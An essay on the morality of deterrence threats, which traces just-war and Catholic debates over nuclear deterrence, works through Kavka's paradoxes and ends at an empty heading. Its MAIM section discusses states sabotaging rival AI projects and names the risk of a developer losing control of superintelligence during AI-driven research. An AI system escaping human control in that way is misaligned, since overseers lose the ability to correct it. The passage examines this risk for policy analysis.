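# The moral paradox of deterrence when AI facilities are threatened instead of cities

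## What is being threatened, and why is it a moral question?

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect that it will fail or bring them more harm than gain. Since the 1950s the word has mostly meant nuclear deterrence. The United States, the Soviet Union and later other nuclear powers discouraged attack by threatening a devastating reply, much of which would have fallen on people who had no say in whether their government attacked anyone. For decades philosophers and churches have asked whether a government may make such a threat at all, even if it keeps the peace and is never carried out. Since 2025 some strategists have proposed that rival powers instead threaten the data centers and laboratories where the other side builds advanced AI. It is not obvious how much the moral question changes when the target is a data center rather than a city.

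### Punishment and denial

A government can deter by punishment, threatening to hurt the aggressor afterwards, or by denial, convincing the aggressor that the attempt will fail. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* explains denial with the example of a parked car. A driver who fits a camera and leaves nothing worth stealing on the seat makes a thief more likely to choose an easier target.

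Deterrence by punishment raises an attacker's expected losses, while deterrence by denial lowers its chance of success. Suppose a government values a neighboring province at 100, thinks it has an 80 percent chance of taking it, and expects to lose 50 in the attempt. Its expected gain is 80 − 50 = 30, so it attacks. If the neighbor credibly threatens to inflict a further 40 in damage afterwards, the expected gain becomes 80 − 90 = −10, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. If the neighbor instead fortifies the border until the chance of success drops to 40 percent, the expected gain is also −10, because 40 − 50 = −10. In general, an attack is worthwhile when pG > C, where p is the chance of success, G is the value of the prize and C is the attacker's expected losses.

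Who suffers the extra 40 matters a great deal morally, though it doesn't change the arithmetic. Denial and punishment tend to harm different people. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) builds this difference into a formal model, in which denial disrupts the aggressor's military forces ("guns") and punishment damages civilian values ("butter").

Denial and punishment also differ in how useful they are once deterrence has failed. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, points out that the ability to deny an opponent its objectives influences the opponent's calculations before an attack and helps to fend off the attack if it comes. Punishment is much less useful at that stage, because burning an enemy city does not bring back the one already lost. This is one reason people have doubted both whether such retaliation is moral and whether anyone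 would really order it.

Strategists also classify threats by target. Counterforce targeting means aiming at an enemy's weapons and forces, such as missile silos, bomber bases, submarine ports, and command posts. Countervalue targeting means aiming at cities and economies, which the enemy values but which pose no military threat. In practice, countervalue targeting usually serves punishment.

### How populations became hostages

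Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, initially favored counterforce. In his "No Cities" speech (1962), at the University of Michigan, he argued that if Moscow attacked NATO, the American goal should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population." The speech caused a furor because people feared that a limited nuclear war would seem more feasible and so become more likely. McNamara soon played the idea down, although planning for less than all-out war continued.

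He replaced it with assured destruction. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara (1967) defined this as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He said that the United States kept more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert, averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of them would destroy more than a third of the Soviet Union's population and half of its industry. In his account, an attacker had to be certain that attacking would be suicide for its society, not merely for its military. He added that the threat also had to be credible, which meant that Soviet leaders had to believe the American will to carry it out was unwavering.

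When two powers can each do this to the other, they are in the condition known as mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for threatening cities rather than missiles. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles is most useful to whoever fires first. The other side can see this, so it has a reason to fire even earlier. A weapon that can hit nothing smaller than a city gives its owner no such advantage, so neither side has this reason to strike first. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), Schelling observed that "inhumane" weapons "acquire virtue" for this reason.

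In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling wrote that an air defense with even odds of saving Chicago from a large bomb was a discouraging prospect. But a defense that saved a large part of the American striking force might be more than enough to guarantee retaliation the Russians would find prohibitive. On this view, protecting the weapons is more urgent than protecting the people. Schelling also quoted the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought deterrence might create a need for "super-dirty bombs", because the enemy must fear even the smallest number that could get through.

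Schelling described the balance of terror, if stable, as a modern version of "the exchange of hostages". A medieval ruler backed a promise by physically handing over hostages. With missiles, a government can hold the enemy's women and children hostage while they stay at home, thousands of miles away. Schelling did not mean this as a condemnation. He thought hostages might be the only way for enemies to strike a bargain when they do not trust each other and have no court to go to.

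A hostage population is a body of civilians whose exposure to harm gives a threat against their government its force. If the Soviet population had somehow moved out of reach, McNamara's threat would have lost much of its point, and the same test is useful for other threats. This dependence on civilian exposure makes the hostage comparison uncomfortable for defenders of deterrence, though they can truthfully reply that the people concerned go to work, raise children and mostly never notice the threat.

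### The moral vocabulary

Most of the argument about nuclear threats runs on a few terms that are much older than the weapons.

A conditional intention is a settled plan to do something if a stated condition comes about. A landlord who has firmly decided to evict a tenant if the rent is late again has one, even if the tenant always pays on time after that. Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) starts from a defender who intends to retaliate if a wrongdoer commits some offense. The retaliation could well be wrong, for instance because the wrongdoer is insane or because the blow might land on other people. Yet the intention to retaliate may be what prevents the offense. According to McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, the most familiar objection to nuclear deterrence, and probably the most widely accepted, is that it requires such an intention, and that holding this intention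 is wrong even if nobody ever fires the weapons. McMahan rejects this argument but believes there are other strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence.

Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, is the just-war rule that no one may deliberately attack civilians. Even if an air force may bomb a barracks, it may not try to break the soldiers' morale by bombing the suburb where their families live.

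Proportionality is the rule that unintended harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the expected gain. A commander who levels a full apartment block to destroy one truck of ammunition breaks this rule, even if he regrets the residents' deaths. Lazar (2017) recounts in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* that modern discussion of both rules starts from the philosopher Michael Walzer, and that a later school, led by McMahan, has badly damaged Walzer's defense of them. The rules' philosophical foundations are less settled than their familiarity might suggest.

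The last term is double effect, the doctrine that harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible where the same harm, intended, is not. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, has two bomber pilots: one kills civilians in order to weaken the enemy's resolve, the other bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, and only the second may be acting permissibly, even if the number of dead is the same. One traditional version of the doctrine sets four conditions:

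- The act itself must be good or at least neutral.
- The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one.
- The good effect must not come about by means of the bad one.
- There must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

This doctrine is more demanding than people sometimes think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that calling deaths a side effect does not excuse them, because the gain must still be large enough and the agent must still look for a less harmful way to achieve it. Walzer goes further and holds that attackers must accept extra risk to themselves, or give up some benefit, to limit the harm. A well-known difficulty is that some harms are so close to the agent's chosen means that it seems like wordplay to call them unintended, and philosophers have not agreed on where to draw the line.

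A retaliatory strike on a city, meant as punishment, fails these conditions fairly clearly. The deaths are the punishment, so a strike on an evacuated city would not carry out the threat. The threat is harder to judge than the strike because nobody dies as long as deterrence works.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper proposes an AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction (MAD) called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging the project. The three are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

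The reasoning starts from a dilemma described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and put every state in danger, including itself. Both outcomes are bad for the rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and their threat to do so may be enough to keep it from going ahead.

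In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, perhaps including missile defenses good enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. Promises of peaceful use would not help, because Russia, for example, would have no reason to believe American promises. They think the most likely path to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, and that this is also when a developer would be most likely to lose control. They also argue that the threat is feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily, the laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

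Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubted that one state could pull decisively ahead when the United States and China seemed only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that a rival could not close. Much of the case for MAIM depends on this forecast.

Hendrycks and colleagues list what rivals might do, in rising order of severity:

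1. Espionage, to learn what the other side is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders quietly spoil the work.
3. Overt cyberattack, which disrupts the project in plain view, for instance by disabling the systems that cool the chips or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical strikes on data centers.
5. Broader hostilities, which reach beyond AI facilities altogether.

A ranked list of this kind is an escalation ladder. The purpose of publishing one is to let a state express alarm at a low step and be understood.

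Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM is already the default, since spying on and sabotaging an AI project is comparatively easy and states need no treaty to start. They also recommend it, or at least recommend keeping it stable through clear escalation ladders, more openness about AI projects, and data centers built away from cities. Their description could be false, but describing a situation doesn't make anyone to blame for it, whereas a government that follows the recommendation is choosing to make a threat and is responsible for that choice.

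MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM disrupts a project before it is finished. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program and call it preemption. Writers on the ethics of war usually use "pre-emptive" for a first strike against an imminent attack and "preventive" for a strike against a danger that may grow later, and it is debatable which word fits a strike on an unfinished AI system. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a bid for total dominance close enough to an act of war that threatening to sabotage it counts as self-defense. They quote Iskander Rehman of the research institute RAND and colleagues, who consider the threat itself "unilateral and coercive."

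MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, meaning that a state racing for superintelligence should expect to be stopped before it gets there. Rehman and colleagues saw a weakness in this. A state loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as by having its program wrecked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, which must spend heavily on protecting its project, and that a rival that ignores every warning would justify "sober next steps," which they do not specify. But if losing the program is not enough to deter a rival, the threatening side will be tempted to also threaten something the rival values more.

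Still, the central threat is aimed at machines. A training run can be made to fail without killing anyone, and the threat would be just as strong if every civilian in the rival country were safely out of reach, whereas McNamara's depended on civilians being vulnerable. The feature that troubled people about MAD, that it held civilians hostage, therefore seems to be gone. Data centers in the Gulf were bombarded in war in 2026, so it is no longer hypothetical to ask whether anyone is still a hostage when the target is a building full of chips.

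## Why did just-war thinkers and the US Catholic bishops object to threatening cities?

Anyone who objects to a deterrent threat that works has to explain how it wrongs people who are never hurt. Most of the explanations came from writers in the just-war tradition, a body of thought, largely Christian in origin, about when war is justified and how it may be fought. These writers mostly agreed that threatening cities is wrong even when it works, but they disagreed about why and about whether a government has to stop making the threat.

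### Babies on bumpers

In the best-known comparison, the Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey imagined a Labor Day weekend on which nobody dies on American roads because every driver has discovered a baby tied to the front bumper of his car. Ramsey thought this would be a terrible way to regulate traffic, even if it worked perfectly, because it uses the babies to control the drivers.

Walzer thought Ramsey was wrong to compare nuclear deterrence to tying babies to car bumpers to prevent reckless driving. The babies are restrained and probably scarred for life, whereas a resident of Moscow in 1970 could live normally. More importantly, nobody in Ramsey's example intends to kill a baby, and any death would be an accident, but nuclear deterrence needs thousands of trained people who stand ready to kill on command. Walzer instead compared it to a state that deters murder by threatening to kill the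 family and friends of every murderer. Even if the murders stopped, the police never had to kill anyone, and the officials loathed the policy and hoped never to act on it, most people would still find it repugnant. Walzer's explanation is that the officials have committed themselves to murder.

Walzer and Ramsey agreed that if an act would be murder, then threatening it and meaning it is murderous too. The general form of this idea is the Wrongful Intentions Principle: if an act is wrong, intending it is also wrong, even if the intention depends on a condition that never comes about. (Kavka's paradoxes are an attack on this principle.) Walzer also argued that a government can't escape responsibility by having a computer retaliate automatically after an attack. The people who designed the program and the leaders who ordered it are responsible because they planned the retaliation, even if the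 government says that no human being on its side chose it.

### Would the threat still work if no civilian could be hurt?

Ramsey did not want the United States to disarm, but he wanted to find a nuclear threat that a government could make without intending murder. His main proposal was to aim only at military targets, such as invading armies and missile bases, and some isolated economic ones. A nuclear war fought this way would still kill huge numbers of civilians living nearby, and Ramsey believed that the prospect of those deaths would deter an aggressor. Under the doctrine of double effect, the deaths would be unintended side effects of legitimate attacks, and he saw nothing wrong in reminding an enemy that even a just war would unavoidably cause them.

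The difficulty is that any number of deaths large enough to frighten a superpower is likely to be far out of proportion to the value of destroying a missile base. Ramsey answered that the attack should be weighed against the base's military value, and the threat against the war it helps to prevent. Suppose that destroying a base would kill 300,000 bystanders, which is excessive as an act of war. Threatening to destroy it may still be proportionate if the threat helps to prevent a war that would kill a hundred million.

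Walzer replied that this sets no limit on how many deaths a government could threaten, provided it never aimed directly at the victims, because almost any number looks small beside world peace. He also thought that Ramsey could not call the civilian deaths "collateral," because his deterrent depends on them. If strikes on missile bases had only minor and controllable effects on civilians, they would have no part in Ramsey's strategy. A person who designs a policy around an effect is responsible for it and cannot count it as a side effect.

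This objection is a reason to ask of every deterrent threat whether it would still work if no civilian could be hurt. McNamara's threat failed this test. A threat that fails relies on harm to civilians, whatever the weapons are aimed at. A threat to sink an invasion fleet passes, but Ramsey's proposal fails, even though it rules out targeting cities.

The answer will often be "partly," because a weakened threat can still deter. The answer also depends on what the threatened government fears, which may differ from what the threatening government intends it to fear. A threat that passes the test can still be wrong for other reasons, for example because carrying it out would kill far too many bystanders.

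A defender of Ramsey could excuse the officer who launches the missile, but this defense doesn't extend to a government that adopted the policy because of what would happen to the town beside the silo. The officer would fire in exactly the same way if the town were empty, so he does not seem to intend to kill the townspeople, and the Wrongful Intentions Principle does not condemn him as long as the strike itself is proportionate. In *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, a lecture from the early 1980s, the Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez similarly argued that when destruction is a side effect of someone's outward behavior but essential to his purpose, it is part of what he chooses to do. He concluded that "targeting is not the issue." He was considering the American Joint Chiefs' posture statement for fiscal year 1983, which promised retaliation "focused on Soviet values," meaning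 countervalue targeting.

Ramsey had two other ideas in case the prospect of collateral deaths was not enough to deter an enemy. One was that nuclear weapons deter simply by existing. A missile that can hit a silo can also hit a city, so an enemy can never be certain that it won't, however sincerely its owner promises. The other was that a government might deliberately appear willing to destroy cities when it was not. Walzer doubted that either made much moral difference. People don't usually keep rifles because rifles can kill innocent people, but governments keep nuclear weapons because of what everyone knows the weapons could do to a population. A government that depends on this unspoken threat is still responsible for it.

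### Walzer's "supreme emergency"

Walzer held that nuclear deterrence is immoral but that governments may practice it for the time being.

He relied on the idea of a "supreme emergency," in which a political community faces an imminent disaster of the worst kind and can avert it only by breaking the rules of war. His example was Britain in 1940, facing the prospect of a Nazi victory. He used the idea sparingly and refused to apply it to Hiroshima. Japan had already lost the war, and the slaughter that the atomic bomb would supposedly prevent was the United States' own incendiary bombing, carried out in pursuit of unconditional surrender. The United States could have ended the killing by settling for less, so it could not plead necessity.

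Walzer thought deterrence qualifies because a state without nuclear weapons has no defense against an enemy willing to use them. In an ordinary war, an army that obeys the rules may put itself at a disadvantage, but it can usually find some way to compensate. Walzer thought no state capable of making the counter-threat would accept being defenseless, so the emergency has become permanent. Governments threaten something monstrous in order to avoid doing it, and the threat looks defensible compared with carrying it out. They also have a duty to look for other ways to keep the peace, and to take risks to find them.

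A permanent emergency is strange, since people can accept an exception for 1940 partly because they expect it to end. Walzer himself said that supreme emergency is never a stable position. An essay in The New York Review of Books went too far in calling it "intellectual suicide" to say that something is wrong but you just have to do it. Someone who breaks a promise in order to take a stranger to the hospital, for example, may have done the right thing and still owe an apology. A more serious problem is that Walzer gives little guidance on how to tell when the emergency is over, and the judge will usually be the government that owns the weapons.

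### The absolute rejection

Grisez and two other Catholic philosophers, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle, made the longest just-war case against nuclear deterrence in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They allowed no exception for emergencies. As Ruston (1988) summarizes their argument, the Western nuclear powers base their security on threats to destroy cities. Since they are not bluffing, they always hold a conditional intention to massacre the innocent. Jewish and Christian morality forbids that intention in any circumstances, so the West must give up the deterrent at once, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

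Finnis, Boyle and Grisez describe two kinds of threat. New Oxford Review's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* explains that "city swapping" means answering an attack on cities with a comparable strike, while "final retaliation" means devastating the whole enemy society after an unlimited attack. British officials said that attacking civilians was not their primary purpose, and American officials said that they did not target cities "as such." The three dismissed both statements as evasions.

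They also considered whether a government could bluff. A president might secretly decide never to give the order, leaving the enemy as frightened as before. According to The New York Review of Books, they answered that the crews of the missile submarines cannot be bluffing, since they must really intend to launch if the order comes. The system therefore needs many people to hold the forbidden intention, whatever their leader has privately decided. In his lecture, Grisez allowed that such a secret decision would be to the president's credit, but thought that the public policy, and everyone who willingly sustained it, would remain murderous. He compared it to an armed robber who is prepared to shoot but sincerely hopes he won't have to.

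None of the three was a pacifist. Grisez thought that a father may shoot a man who is trying to kidnap his child, and may therefore threaten to do so. He conceded that nuclear weapons might have legitimate uses, such as against an invading fleet. He objected to the threat against cities because of the people it would require killing, among them small children and the elderly.

They thought a disarmed West would at best have to defer to Moscow, as Finland did, and at worst share the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. They denied that anyone could weigh the consequences and show that one alternative was better, because there is no common scale for comparing Soviet rule with nuclear death. Grisez added that the question is what evil people are willing to do, not what evil they are prepared to suffer. The New York Review essay suggested at the time that they might be overrating Soviet strength,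 and in 1991 the Soviet Union dissolved. That makes their advice look less dangerous than they feared, though they had designed their argument not to depend on the consequences.

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, Johnson found the argument of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez so compelling within its own framework "that it hardly matters that it is wrong." He thought they had mistaken a principle with a historical and prudential basis for the absolute commandment not to slay the innocent. The New York Review essay warned that small powers, or even bandits, could extort concessions from disarmed great powers, and that angry electorates might bring to power reckless leaders who rebuilt the arsenals. Innocent people might then be in more danger than before. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez consider these dangers irrelevant, and whether readers agree depends on whether they believe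 that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences of refusing to do them.

Grisez considered nuclear deterrence murderous, but in his lecture he tentatively suggested that, as long as the deterrent exists, aiming openly at cities is less immoral than aiming at missiles. His reason was essentially Schelling's fear of a first strike.

### The bishops' letter of 1983

The American Catholic bishops had once seemed close to Grisez. In a 1976 pastoral letter, which he quotes, they taught that it is wrong to attack civilian populations and also wrong to threaten to attack them as part of a strategy of deterrence. They returned to the subject at much greater length in the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace*, which they approved on May 3, 1983, by 238 votes to 9. They warned readers that its parts did not all have the same authority. Civilian immunity was a binding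 principle, but Catholics of good will could disagree about particular policies, such as whether NATO should renounce the first use of nuclear weapons.

The bishops left no room for disagreement about attacking cities. They said nobody may use nuclear weapons, or any other instrument of mass slaughter, to destroy population centers, even in retaliation after American cities had been hit. They also said that no Christian may carry out an order to deliberately kill noncombatants, and that no government may intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy for preventing nuclear war.

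US intentions therefore mattered a good deal. The bishops asked the government, which assured them that it did not target the Soviet civilian population as such. They accepted this, "in principle at least," as an answer to the charge of aiming at civilians.

But the bishops thought it did not solve a second problem. They had been told that the American nuclear war plan identified 60 "military" targets within Moscow alone, and 40,000 in the Soviet Union as a whole. Officials agreed that in a substantial nuclear exchange, attacks limited to military targets would kill almost as many people as deliberate attacks on cities. The bishops judged that a strike on a military or industrial target in a heavily populated area could violate the rule of proportionality even if nobody aimed at a civilian. It would take "a perverted political policy or moral casuistry," they wrote, to justify "unintentionally"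 killing a million people who happened to live near such a target. More accurate weapons would not solve the problem, since many of them used together could still kill a very large number of people.

The bishops' objection differs from Walzer's. A threat to destroy a command post in Moscow might frighten Soviet leaders just as much if the city were empty, in which case it would pass the test of reliance. The bishops argue that carrying it out could still be wrong because people live in the city. Their reasoning applies to anything of military value built among homes, whether or not the target or the weapon is nuclear.

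Having said all this, the bishops did not condemn deterrence. They gave it "strictly conditioned moral acceptance," following Pope John Paul II, who had told the United Nations in June 1982 that deterrence based on balance could still be morally acceptable as a step toward disarmament. They set three conditions:

- Deterrence may serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, which rules out planning to fight a prolonged nuclear war or to prevail in one.
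- A government may keep enough weapons to deter but may not seek superiority.
- Deterrence must be a step toward progressive disarmament, and the bishops wanted every new weapon or doctrine judged by whether it made disarmament more likely.

These conditions led the bishops to oppose missiles that were both vulnerable to attack and able to destroy hardened targets quickly, since such weapons seem useful mainly in a first strike. They called for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, a comprehensive test ban, and an immediate halt to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear systems, provided that both sides could verify the halt. They also saw no situation that could justify starting a nuclear war, however small.

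### Too lenient or too strict?

Michael Quinlan, a longtime British defence official, accepted deterrence but thought that the bishops had defended it badly. In *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Quinlan (1987) sorted the possible views into three: that using and possessing nuclear weapons are both always wrong, that some uses might be right and so possession can be too, and that use is always wrong but possession can be right. He thought that each view faced a difficulty that would normally be reason to reject it, but that one of them must be true. He read the bishops as forbidding virtually all use while allowing possession, and asked how it could be legitimate, or effective, to keep weapons that nobody may ever use. Such weapons would do little to deter an enemy who believed that the bishops' teaching governed American policy.

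Quinlan believed that some uses of nuclear weapons might be justified. The bishops had argued that almost any use would probably end in catastrophe, and he replied that escalation is a series of human choices, not a chemical chain reaction. He argued that leaders on both sides would be appalled, and that they would not have to hurry because they would have large reserve forces that the enemy could not easily destroy. But he admitted that a harder problem was how a final blow heavy enough to deter could avoid being indiscriminate. Some commentators, including people reportedly close to the drafting, denied that the bishops had meant an absolute ban on use, and one priest wrote approvingly of the letter's "purposeful ambiguity." Quinlan replied that the whole moral analysis depended on the point this left unclear. The French bishops took a starker version of the same position in November 1983.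 According to The New York Review of Books, they seem to have held both that the West had to threaten mass destruction and that carrying out the threat would be sinful.

From the other side, Grisez had already attacked the idea, then popular among some American bishops, of tolerating the deterrent while disarmament went forward. He argued that a person can tolerate someone else's wrongdoing, for example out of respect for that person's freedom, but not his own, because he can stop it. He also noted that arms talks had so far limited weapons but made little progress toward eliminating them. The bishops acknowledged that many in their own ranks opposed deterrence, and that these critics were right to worry that others would use a conditional acceptance to support an arms buildup.

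Quinlan and Grisez wanted opposite policies, but both saw the same problem. If a government may not intend to strike cities, and nearly every other use of the weapons is likely to be disproportionate, it is hard to say what the permitted deterrent threatens. The natural answer, which was one of Ramsey's ideas, is that the weapons frighten people merely by existing, whatever their owners intend. But that fear still depends on what the weapons could do to civilians.

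More accurate weapons have since changed one of the premises. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, calls an early version of the submarine-launched Polaris missile indiscriminate because it could land far enough from its target to kill many thousands of civilians. The United States now deploys a much more accurate bomb whose yield can be set to a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's. A threat to use such a weapon against an isolated military base could come closer to passing the test than any threat possible when Ramsey wrote. Sagan thinks strategists still need to debate whether weapons like this improve deterrence, and the bishops' warning about cumulative deaths would apply to any large number of them.

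### Catholic teaching since the Cold War

Ten years after their letter, the American bishops reconsidered the question in *The Harvest of Justice Is Sown in Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1993). They reported that some people thought the conditional acceptance of deterrence was still valid, because arsenals were shrinking and some nuclear threats remained. Others wanted to withdraw it because the Soviet threat had gone, the nuclear powers showed no sign of accepting abolition, and it was awkward to ask other countries to forgo weapons that Americans considered morally necessary for themselves. The bishops kept their conditional acceptance but tightened its terms. They rejected any use of nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear threats, and they said that eliminating the weapons should be a goal of policy as well as a moral ideal.

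Pope Francis went further in November 2017, when he told a Vatican conference on disarmament that possessing nuclear weapons deserved firm condemnation, as did threatening to use them. National Catholic Reporter says this strengthened the church's position, since he called possession for deterrence "immoral", and not only use. He repeated the judgment in 2019, in a passage that *Pope Leo and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes, and warned that future generations would condemn leaders who spoke of peace without acting to bring it about. The change is smaller than it looks, because John Paul II and the American bishops had accepted deterrence as a stage on the way to disarmament, and that description became harder to defend the longer the nuclear powers kept their arsenals.

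His successor, Leo XIV, has held the same position. On February 4, 2026, the day before the New START treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired, he appealed for something better than "the logic of fear and distrust." The Holy See (2026) told diplomats in New York that April that relying on deterrence was already "strategically and morally questionable," and on May 1 it urged all states to join the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

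Leo has also cast doubt on the tradition that supplied most of these arguments. America (2026) reports that one sentence in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* drew "inordinate attention" for raising the question of whether just-war theory is still relevant. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* interprets him as reaffirming that the theory is outdated, and criticizes him for giving no meaningful explanation and citing only an encyclical by Francis that also lacks one. Dropping the theory would remove a standard argument for permitting some wars, but it would not make threats against cities easier to defend, because the ban on deliberately killing innocent people does not depend on that argument.

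In his peace message of December 2025, *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV for the LIX World Day*, Leo XIV (2025) objected that the deterrent power of military might, "especially nuclear deterrence," rests on relations between nations built on "fear and domination by force." The objection does not mention civilians, and the word "especially" implies that he was not thinking only of nuclear weapons. By that standard, a threat could spare every civilian and still be objectionable, because one country would be using fear to control another.

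## Can it be right to intend what it would be wrong to do?

Most just-war writers assumed that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. In 1978 Kavka argued that nuclear deterrence may be an exception, though he was not defending nuclear weapons themselves. He thought deterrence shows that several things nearly everyone believes about right acts and good people cannot all be true.

### Special deterrent situations

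Kavka imagines a superpower, nation N, that believes only the threat of nuclear retaliation will reliably stop its rival from attacking or blackmailing it. N also believes the threat has to be sincere, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. And N recognizes that if the rival destroyed it in a surprise attack anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery, and perhaps add enough fallout to wipe out the human race.

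Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. A defender is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense, he probably has to form a conditional intention to harm innocent people.
2. Having that intention would very likely deter the offense.
3. The offense and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offense, or less.
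4. If the offense happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The hardest condition to meet is the need for a real intention. Deterrence depends only on what the enemy believes, so a good bluff is normally enough, and Kavka expected few real cases for this reason. But a bluff may fail if the defender is a poor liar, is a group that has to decide collectively, or faces an enemy who knows the defender too well. Strategists often said that nuclear threats work only if the government means them. If they were right, the balance of terror may have been a special deterrent situation.

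Kavka also needs the moral premise that when an enormous amount is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results. He restricts this premise in three ways. It applies only to preventing great harm, not to gaining great benefits. People must be likely to suffer serious injustice otherwise. And the act may involve at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. He added the last restriction so that even some absolutists could agree, since someone who holds that killing the innocent is wrong whatever the consequences can still accept a small risk of doing it. Grisez could not agree, because he thought that intending to kill the innocent was forbidden too.

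### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that without a nuclear threat there is a 10 percent chance that the rival attacks and kills 100 million people. The expected number of deaths is 0.10 × 100 million = 10 million. If the defender makes a sincere threat, the chance of an attack falls to 1 percent, but an attack would now lead to retaliation that kills another 100 million people, for a total of 200 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is then 0.01 × 200 million = 2 million. The threat saves 8 million lives on average, so on Kavka's premise the defender should form the intention to retaliate.

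Now suppose that deterrence fails and the attack kills 100 million people. Retaliating would not save any of them, and it would raise the death toll to 200 million. Cutting the chance of attack from 10 percent to 1 percent was an excellent reason to make the threat, but it is no reason to carry out the threat now, because nobody can deter an attack that has already happened. Retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered the attack, but almost everyone it killed would be innocent.

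The case for the threat depends on how well it works. The threat would do more harm than good if the chance of an attack stayed above 5 percent. At 6 percent, for example, the expected number of deaths would be 12 million. The harms of attack and retaliation would still be equal, so comparing them is not enough. In a later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka replaced that condition with the requirement that the expected results substantially favor having the intention.

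The totals also don't show who is at risk. The threat cuts the defender's expected deaths from 10 million to 1 million but raises the rival's from zero to 1 million. This new danger to the rival's civilians matters to some of Kavka's critics.

### The three paradoxes

Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which says that it is wrong to intend what one knows it would be wrong to do. Kavka admitted that the principle is so natural that philosophers rarely argue for it. A would-be murderer whose victim dies of a heart attack first is as bad as a successful one. A man who has resolved to kill his neighbor at the next insult is no better because the insult never comes.

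Kavka argues that people normally judge an intention by the act it aims at because the act is usually the intention's only important result. A deterrent intention also has what he calls autonomous effects, which don't depend on anyone performing the act. It changes what somebody else does, and if it succeeds, the occasion for the act never arises. The defender may have no wish to retaliate. He wants to have the intention because it will prevent an attack, and he accepts some risk that he will act on it.

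The second paradox is that a rational and morally good person may be unable to form the intention, even when forming it is right. He knows that the reasons against retaliating are conclusive. He isn't good if he doesn't treat them as conclusive for himself, and he isn't rational if he does but is still disposed to retaliate. A vengeful person could form the intention without this difficulty. The paradox contradicts what Kavka calls the Right-Good Principle, which holds that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation.

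The third is that a good person in this position may have reason to corrupt himself. He can't just decide to be vengeful, so he has to start some process, such as reeducation, that he hopes will make him care more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka compares him to a lazy student who enrolls at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. This conclusion contradicts the Virtue Preservation Principle, that it is wrong to deliberately make oneself less virtuous. A similar paradox applies to leaders who are already somewhat corrupt. If a president's vengefulness keeps the chance of an attack at 1 percent, it would be wrong for him to make himself more virtuous.

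The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice his moral integrity, because if the sacrifice is justified, his integrity is intact. Kavka replied that a person can lose his virtue either by doing something wrong or by starting a process, perhaps for excellent reasons, that makes him a worse person. Nagel's argument rules out only a justified loss of the first kind.

Kavka thought all three paradoxes arise because people judge acts largely by their results and persons largely by their character, and assume that the two judgments will agree. A strict utilitarian can accept the paradoxes as surprising truths, and someone who thinks that only the state of a person's will matters can reject all three. Kavka believed most people's morality lies between these extremes, and he saw no satisfactory way for them to resolve the paradoxes.

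### Can a defender avoid having the intention?

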